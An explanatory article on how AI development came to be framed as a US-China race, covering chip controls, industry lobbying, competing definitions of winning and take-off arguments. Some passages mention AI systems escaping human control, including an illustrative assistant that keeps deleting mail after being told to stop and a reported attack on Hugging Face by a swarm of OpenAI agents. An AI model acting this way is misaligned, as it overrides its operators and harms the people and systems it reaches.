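# The US-China AI race framing, and whether winning on industrial capacity and token volume reduces catastrophic risk

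## How AI development came to be described as a race with China

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since about 2017, American officials, executives and commentators have increasingly described AI development as a race that one of the two countries will win. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins." People who accept this description can judge a new power station, a safety rule or a limit on chip exports by whether it helps the United States stay ahead of China.

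Staying ahead of China may or may not make an AI catastrophe less likely. People in this debate use "catastrophe" to mean harm on a very large scale, whether from deliberate misuse, an accident, a war or AI systems that escape human control.

### Terms used in the debate

An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). The model takes in and produces tokens, which are small units of text, sound or image. "Cat" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "thermostat" may take two or three. Token volume is the number of tokens that models process in a given period.

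During training, a company runs enormous amounts of data through the model while a program gradually adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. A phone keyboard that adapts to its owner's favourite words does something similar on a tiny scale. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, such as a request to shorten an email.

Both activities need compute, the processing power of chips. A laptop can run a small model slowly for one user, but a service with millions of users needs buildings full of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones.

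The AI stack consists of the layers that AI depends on: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Writers differ on what the stack includes. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy journal, counts chips, data storage and large general-purpose models in the "American AI technology stack" that the Trump administration wants to export. In this debate, a country's industrial capacity means the energy, chips, data centres and manufacturing it can use to build and run AI at scale.

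A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models lose this label quickly as more capable ones are released. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The maker cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Several of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. In a minor case, an assistant program asked to tidy its owner's inbox might start deleting messages and continue after the owner tells it to stop. The warnings of 2026 concern the same failure in systems that can break into computer networks.

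### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls, 2017–2022

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American talk of a race took off in reaction. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the most detailed account of what followed in Washington. It quotes a sponsored piece in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, dates the idea slightly earlier, to the mid-2010s, and argues that it has since been used mainly by people with industry motives,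 chiefly to oppose regulation.

An early example came in 2018, at a Senate hearing on privacy held after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

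Military suppliers wanted money from the government. In 2019 Mark Esper, then secretary of defence, urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and pointed to China's ambitions. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, a data analysis company whose chief executive also warned of Chinese dominance, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The order of events does not prove that the warnings led to the sales, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to want the products.

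The idea gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. The commissioners wrote in their report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

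In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the controls to a handful of people. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, took technology posts in the White House. This history suggests that industry alone did not invent the race, since the controls closed off part of a very large market to Nvidia, and some of the people behind them had come to AI through a concern about catastrophe.

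ChatGPT led officials to adopt a more ambitious rationale for the policy. They began to think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. They came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, so that a small lead could turn into a very large one. Whoever got there first, they reasoned, would therefore hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. Since developers would need huge amounts of compute to reach AGI, and China depended on foreign technology for the best chips, officials concluded that the way to stop China was to restrict its access to chips. Axios reporters who interviewed President Biden's senior advisers in January 2025 concluded that the administration had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

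Two essays published in 2024 spread the same reasoning outside government. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying rivals access to chips. Authoritarian governments could then share in the economic benefits if they moved towards democracy, or else face a coalition with an AI-enhanced military. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and energy capacity, because "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion.

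### DeepSeek and the turn to deregulation and exports

On 20 January 2025 Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known in the West, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower price. The next day Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Investors reacted to R1 a few days after its release, and Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value in a single session, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

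Americans who saw AI development as a race with China drew different policy lessons from R1. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei thought the chip controls should be tighter. In *AI's global race in the dark*, Axios quoted him calling DeepSeek "beholden to an authoritarian government" that would behave far less cautiously if it matched the United States in AI.

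Sacks's interpretation became policy. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he cautioned them against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The summits had begun in Britain in 2023 as meetings on AI safety, and Vance's speech departed from that in both subject and tone. In July 2025, at an event titled "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that "America is going to win it", and the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for fewer rules and faster construction.

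The new officials also defined winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The Biden-era case for chip controls had assumed that sudden AGI could give one country a permanent advantage. Without that assumption, keeping chips from China gains less and costs American companies more. For Sacks, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which gave the government a reason to sell. Trump's advisers thus argued for selling chips so that China would not win, which had also been the Biden officials' stated reason for restricting them. The administration went on to approve exports to China, under conditions, of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one step below the company's best.

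The two presidents did differ, but by less than a short summary suggests. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 opinion column in Hindustan Times, points out that both administrations kept the most advanced chips out of China, with fair success, and that Washington had recently tightened its controls again. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's edge (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). "Deregulation" also describes only part of Trump's policy. He removed safety rules, but CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank on regulation, finds that his government moved away from a market-driven approach and asserted state influence over the whole AI stack, mostly in the name of the race. CERRE judges that this brings federal policy closer to the Chinese model.

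Agreement that the United States must beat China has settled very little about what the country should do. Policy came from beliefs about what the winner would gain and how quickly anyone could win, which officials rarely stated as openly as they talked about the race.

### The statements of September 2026

In late August 2026, Trump used the race argument against the many Americans who objected to data centres going up near their homes, warning that the backlash could give China the upper hand in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). At a Breitbart event in Washington on 8 September, Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and added that "nothing else would matter" if the Chinese pulled ahead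 in AI. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* links the remarks to the dispute over data centres and to concern that Chinese open-weight models had become nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost.

Bessent also argued against slowing down. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He complained that the companies running the largest data centres had done a bad job of explaining AI to the public. His claim that American defences would count for nothing if China won makes sense only if a lead in AI is decisive. That belief had shaped Biden's chip controls, and Krishnan had dismissed the AGI version of it. The administration was now using both ideas of the race, one to justify selling chips and the other to justify building without a pause.

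Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post quoted by CityNews in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

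Trump answered on 13 September, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, "We're leading China in AI," and saying he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for the alarm. The next day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson responded that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Johnson wanted the companies themselves to take the lead in making AI safer.

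Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead". He said he supported their slowing down if their unreleased models frightened them, and that they should stop pretending they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack using their products would expose them to lawsuits. His answer is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement five days earlier that falling behind China would be fatal, because a government that believed this would hardly be indifferent to two of the country's leading laboratories slowing down.

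### Who promotes the race, and what they gain

Axios wrote in July 2025 that the call to "beat China" was coming largely from the AI industry. The best documented case is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. How much the warning contributed to the veto is unknown. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, notes that opponents also widely used ordinary economic arguments about free innovation, and Newsom devoted much of his veto message to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models.

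There is better evidence that lobbyists believe the argument works. Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that Washington policymakers who start out in favour of regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, calling this an open secret.

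In its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright limits on training data. It argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted material anyway, so American companies under tighter limits would fall behind. Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* quotes a passage in which OpenAI applies the same argument to state regulation, asking the federal government for a voluntary partnership that would cancel any benefit China might gain from American companies having to obey "overly burdensome state laws". Some of these requests may be good policy. But OpenAI would profit from all of them, and a reader can assess each on its merits without assuming that the outcome of a global race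 depends on it.

The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

AI companies and their investors have since put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). Before the November 2026 midterms it had raised more than $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. It also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose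 2025 advertisements warned of a race with China and whose chief executive argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, May 2026) relayed a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

Several officials who now set AI policy come from the same circle of companies and investors. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI; and Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount. These ties are evidence of access, but it is harder to establish whether they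 changed any decision. People who move between AI companies and government may have believed the same things in both jobs.

Much of this evidence comes through one publication, Transformer, which also has interests to declare. It discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. A sceptic could reasonably expect such an outlet to favour AI regulation. The article nevertheless covers the funder's own involvement. It lists Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that helped to shape Biden's containment policy, as well as its $30 million grant to OpenAI and the foundation's close links with Anthropic.

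The article summarises a longer paper, then still forthcoming, that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Hashim edits Transformer and is also the journalist Responsible Statecraft quotes on lobbyists' use of China, so the two accounts overlap. The slogans, testimony and donations are on the public record. The article's broader claim that companies sold Washington the idea is an interpretation, and the origins of the chip controls count against its simplest version.

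In June 2026 OpenAI reported that actors originating in China had used its models in operations meant to influence the American debate about AI. Rosen, in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026), treats this as proof that China is interfering in the fight over data centres. Because OpenAI needs those data centres, there is reason to want independent confirmation of its report. Even if the operations were confirmed, they would do little to explain why residents object to data centres being built near them.

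### The sincere fear of Chinese dominance

Many advocates of the race do not sell chips or models. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, argued at a hearing in 2026 that AI was already changing "how we fight wars, run our government, and operate companies", and that "we cannot afford a future where Beijing dominates this technology". The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch told the same hearing that "the stakes could not be higher", according to AEI, a conservative think tank. The Chinese government already censors and surveils its citizens and has a large military, and these advocates worry that the best AI would give it new means of repression at home and coercion abroad.

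Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out this fear at greater length. *2028* predicts that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress citizens "at unprecedented scale" and to shift the balance of power among nations, and argues that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to secure their lead. The AI news site The Decoder summarised the proposed remedy as defending the democracies' advantage in compute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they handicap its Chinese competitors. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that China's $50 billion AI market is effectively closed to American industry, and he argues that export bans push Chinese rivals to build better chips.

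Huang has adopted the language of the race with little change in the policy he asks for. In 2025 he told CNN that it did not much matter who got there first. In December 2026 he wrote in a statement to Congress defending chip sales to China that "America must win the global AI competition", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. Amodei's record suggests more than salesmanship, since he has kept the same view of Beijing while asking for limits that would slow his own company.

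Critics who have studied the subject mostly accept that the fear is real. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, opposes Washington's strategy of maximum acceleration and maximum denial but grants that it "reflects genuine strategic concerns". The scholars He and Heeks, who reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war", find that security is the main driver, because officials and analysts see AI as a technology with military as well as civilian uses and as part of an ideological contest. Their review also lists objections, including that the story exaggerates China's capabilities and promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

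Both findings can be true. Companies had a reason to amplify a fear that many officials already felt, and their money helps explain why Americans hear it so often when a safety bill or a data centre is under discussion. That does not show whether the fear is justified. People can share the fear without supporting faster development. In the September 2026 essay that called for slower development, Amodei also repeated his demand for tighter chip controls on China, as The Straits Times noted in *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). He wanted the United States to keep its lead and use some of it to work on safety.

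## What winning would mean, and whether this is a race at all

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" leaves unclear what the winner would gain. American officials use the word "race" for at least four different contests, and a policy that helps in one can hurt in another. Selling chips to China, for instance, might raise American companies' share of the world market while helping Chinese developers catch up at the frontier.

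In the strict sense, a competition is a race if it meets three conditions. The competitors are heading for the same finish line, and everyone can tell when one of them has crossed it. Whoever gets there first takes most of the prize. The result is also hard to reverse, so a loser who finishes a year later cannot claim an equal share. Many serious competitions don't meet these conditions. Carmakers have competed for customers for more than a century, and some have gone bankrupt, but none has won the market for good.

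### The Moon, the bomb and the power station

The Moon landing of 1969 meets all three conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to put people on the Moon, nearly all the prestige went to the country that did it first, and no later landing could change which country that was. The White House's AI Action Plan invokes the space race as a precedent. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson, accepts that the race metaphor may have suited the Moon landing because it had a "flag-on-the-Moon moment". But losing did the Soviet Union little military harm, and it remained a superpower for another two decades.

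People who expect AGI to settle everything tend to have the atomic bomb in mind. That race had a clear finish line, a working weapon, and the United States reached it in July 1945. But Graylin points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and the United States found no way to turn it into permanent dominance. The project had also begun as a race against a different rival, Germany, because British and American scientists feared a German bomb. It continued even after Allied investigators had learned, by the end of 1944, that the Germans were nowhere near one.

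Electrification meets none of the conditions. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after their owners rebuilt production around electric motors. Countries that electrified well grew richer, and latecomers could buy the same generators. A government that thinks AI is like electricity has good reason to hurry, but no reason to think coming second would be disastrous.

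### Four contests under one word

The same conditions give different answers for the four contests that people call the AI race.

| Contest | Common finish line? | Does most of the prize go to the first? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to AGI or superintelligence | Only if people agree on what counts | Only if the leader pulls away faster than rivals can copy | Only if the leader uses the lead to hold rivals back |
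| Largest share of the world market | No | In part | Depends on how costly it is to switch suppliers |
| Widest use at home | No | No | No |
| Military adoption | No, short of a war | For a time | Only after a decisive war |

Reaching AGI first comes closest to a race, though nobody has settled where the finish line is. Some people avoid this problem by talking about the size of the American lead instead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people on a trip to Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer. The implicit answer, she writes, was that a larger lead is always better, which is a goal with no end point.

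Trump's advisers have used market share as a measure of victory, and the dispute over it is about how easily customers can leave. A May 2026 article in Foreign Policy warns that cheap Chinese open models may become global standards and "prove hard to displace", even by more advanced technology. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any supplier can lock in its customers. A telephone network becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, but AI models show little of this effect, and many users switch between them according to price and convenience. Arbel and Tokson grant that both sides have strong arguments. A company that has rebuilt its software around one model will find it harder to leave than a person who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday.

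Domestic use of AI is the least race-like of the four. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI well takes nothing away from a hospital in Sichuan. Governments care how the two countries compare because faster growth pays for larger armies, but that effect builds up over decades.

Military adoption has no finish line either, but if war broke out, the lead a country held at that moment could matter enormously. One interviewee told The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to command systems. On this view, a three-month gap between the best models "can disappear quickly". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a strategy based on the principles that speed wins and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than moving imperfectly.

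*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* distinguishes several races, including one to build the world's technology stack. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay first published in Foreign Affairs, says the premise of a single finish line and a single victor is misleading.

### The argument that the race is not real

In Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Arbel and Tokson make the fullest case against the race metaphor. They think an American lead is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. They describe military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end, in which a country that gets ahead gains a temporary edge, as countries with new weapons usually have.

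They also argue that running faster can help the other side, because knowledge about AI leaks. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

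Their best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Researchers had long suspected that a model would solve harder problems if it could use more computation to work through them before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the idea succeeded at scale, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The timing suggests that o1 helped DeepSeek, but four months is short enough that DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so we can't tell how much time o1 saved it.

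Some technologies spread far more slowly than AI. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, where leads have lasted for decades. They attribute this to the huge capital and hard-won manufacturing skill these industries need, whereas AI advances spread through papers, online access to models and researchers who change jobs. But AI developers need chips made with this lithography, so the ideas in a frontier model may spread within months while the means of running it at scale stay scarce for years. Arbel and Tokson partly concede this when they say policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead in chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation.

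### How a short lead could become decisive

Defenders of the race have a serious reply based on AI that does AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine could dominate the world. The answer depends heavily on how fast the machine improves.

Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI systems take over the research and capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but the capability gap can grow much larger even if the follower stays six months behind.

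Palladium, a political magazine, describes a scenario in which self-improving models "take off", each one training a more powerful successor. Their skill at cyber warfare might allow their owner to disrupt other countries' attempts to train models at all. If these assumptions hold, AI would give its owner a permanent strategic advantage and be worth pursuing "at nearly any cost".

Several assumptions all have to hold. AI has to speed up all of research, including experiments that tie up scarce chips for weeks, not just coding. The leader has to keep its methods and model weights secret, although rivals would have strong reasons to steal them. Better models then have to give the leader real power before the follower catches up.

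Arbel and Tokson doubt the first of these. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that each further step in AI performance has so far required multiplying the computing effort. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and think China may do better there. As evidence they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid, which cannot be right. The American grid has well over 1,000 gigawatts of capacity, and The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts all of China's additions since 2020 at nearly 2,000 gigawatts, against roughly 200 in the United States. China does build much faster, but Qian argues that electricity does not make up for missing chips, and that advanced chips and memory are the binding constraint. If she is right, the bottleneck favours the United States, which weakens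 this part of the argument against a lasting lead.

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that can be kept from competitors. It grants that a superintelligence take-off would qualify, but reports that even many bullish researchers increasingly doubt one will happen, and adds that China follows too closely for anyone to break away. Its report of growing doubt about a take-off is now dated. In September 2026 Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors as a reason to slow down, and he runs one of the companies best placed to observe it.

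The evidence from R1 and earlier releases cannot settle the dispute, because it shows how fast competitors copied discoveries made mostly by people. Nobody yet knows whether they could copy as fast if a leading company's AI systems were making discoveries every week and the company released none of the results. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that people who put frontier innovation first assume breakthroughs will compound and be hard to replicate, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

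### What the winner would do with the lead

Even if the United States gained a very large lead, China would still have its factories, scientists and nuclear weapons, and in time it could build similar systems. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the United States could make a military victory last in only three ways. It could conquer China. It could destroy China's capacity for AI research and then monitor the country continually to stop it from starting again. Or it could threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They think officials considering any of these options owe the public an open debate.

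A less violent possibility is that a country with far better AI might repeatedly sabotage its rival's computers without killing anyone. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* imagines the roles reversed, with China far enough ahead to break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could not hack back, since China's better AI would also be defending Chinese networks. The post asks "Launch nukes?" to make the point that cyberattacks lack the mutual deterrence of nuclear war. But the sabotage might not stay bloodless, because a government that watched its economy disappear would still have its missiles. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's missiles, because many of the country's nuclear systems are not on any network.

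Researchers disagree about whether AGI would concentrate power in this way. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive power. In the second case, the first country to reach AGI would gain little lasting dominance and would face more people able to do it great harm.

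A lead could also serve the more modest purpose of letting the US act on each breakthrough before its rivals can. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) accepts that discoveries made with AI will spread rapidly, including to rivals, and treats the short period before they do as Washington's opportunity. The government would need a standing ability to spot a breakthrough, judge its importance and turn it into a security capability before others did. With a newly discovered software flaw, that could mean repairing American systems first. This use of a lead does not depend on a final victory, but the government would have to repeat the work after every breakthrough, with no guarantee of being first next time.

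### The missile gap

A country can also misjudge what its opponent is doing. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare the American alarm over DeepSeek with the alarm over Sputnik in 1957.

In the same period the US Air Force used estimates of what Soviet factories could produce to forecast that Moscow would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. That was several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, a shortfall known as the "missile gap". In September 1961 a US national intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was far ahead, but it kept building. According to Progressive Hub, an advocacy site, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara settled on 1,200 missiles, although analysts in his own department thought substantially fewer would be enough for deterrence. He rejected a proposal from the air force's Strategic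 Air Command for as many as 10,000.

A Foreign Policy essay from autumn 2026, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika relayed in Russian, draws on this history to warn that Washington may now be making a more fundamental mistake than miscounting, because China may be in a different race. According to the essay, Washington concentrates on how good each country's models are, while Beijing judges success by how widely people and companies use AI, at home and abroad.

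The missile gap is a weak warning about miscounting, because Soviet missiles were secret, whereas anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts them about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Estimates differ by some months, but an error as large as the twentyfold one of the 1950s is unlikely for models that are already on the market. Washington could more easily be wrong about models that Chinese companies have not released, or about what the Chinese government wants. The forecasters of 1957 were also right that the United States had a rival, though they got the number of missiles and the date wrong. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

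### What China says it is aiming for

Chinese policy documents give the essay a good deal of support. In August 2025 the government published its AI Plus plan, which treats AI as something to build into the rest of the economy. The plan's best-known targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear what "penetration" means, and a country could probably meet such a target by counting phones that have an AI assistant. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for carrying out AI Plus in full. Neither document sets a date for reaching AGI.

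The government followed with more specific plans in January 2026, when it said that by 2027 it wanted 1,000 AI agents for industry, 500 worked-out uses for them and 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others. The Foreign Policy essay connects these plans to China's strength in manufacturing. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined. Small specialised models trained on factory data can be useful without being near the frontier.

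Observers with quite different politics read China's aims similarly. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, finds that the US and China are in several respects "running very different races". Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a hawkish column that warns of an American defeat, agrees that China is competing to scale its technology cheaply rather than to develop the best technology. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that Party leaders see Chinese society as inherently unstable and in need of constant management, and that this shapes what they want from AI in ways that talk of a race obscures.

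Qian complains that Americans reading Chinese policy documents often confuse aims with achievements. A second essay relayed by Minval Politika, from Foreign Affairs, argues that the United States is ahead in putting AI to use. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments rushed to adopt its models, but much of the adoption proved shallow. Many bought stand-alone machines instead of connecting the models to their own software, and some small hospitals had no information systems that could supply the data. The AI Plus targets are therefore good evidence of Beijing's aims but not of what it has achieved.

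Chinese companies talk about AGI much more freely than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's primary objective, and he has since spoken of superintelligence. McGee writes in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots* that China is not promising a new era that will begin at a "magic AGI moment", which describes government planners better than it describes the companies.

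Chinese AI companies' daily work is mostly commercial. According to another article in The Cipher Brief, Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, and MiniMax earns roughly 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract customers to its cloud service. Executives also have reasons to talk about AGI that have little to do with national strategy. As in California, such talk helps them recruit researchers and impress investors.

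The contrast between an American pursuit of AGI and a Chinese focus on deployment can also mislead. According to The Freedom Frequency, some Chinese researchers believe that combining models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving models alone. If they are right, a programme to put AI in factories is also a way of pursuing AGI. And a company that stays six months behind the frontier is doing most of what it takes to reach it, regardless of its government's stated policy.

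### Signs of a state AGI project, and how fast China could start one

One sign that China now has the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described in 2017 would be the government taking advanced chips, China's scarcest AI resource, from ByteDance, Alibaba and their competitors and giving them to a single programme. Leading researchers might also leave rival companies for the same institution and stop publishing. Budgets might include milestones for general intelligence or automated research instead of factory quotas. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but several together would be hard to explain as industrial policy. Company ambitions and adoption targets would not be enough to show that such a project exists.

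In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that the authorities consider "world-leading". Alibaba then announced its newest Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to attack computers. The proposal is a possible sign that China is preparing a secret push for AGI, since a government doing so might want to keep its best models at home. But a government worried about hackers might want the same thing, and American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months.

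The episode does show how quickly Chinese policy can move. In July Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which many observers took as a firm commitment to open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and judged that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims. The draft ban came about three months later. *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, covers three futures for Chinese AI, from letting companies release what they like to full nationalisation.

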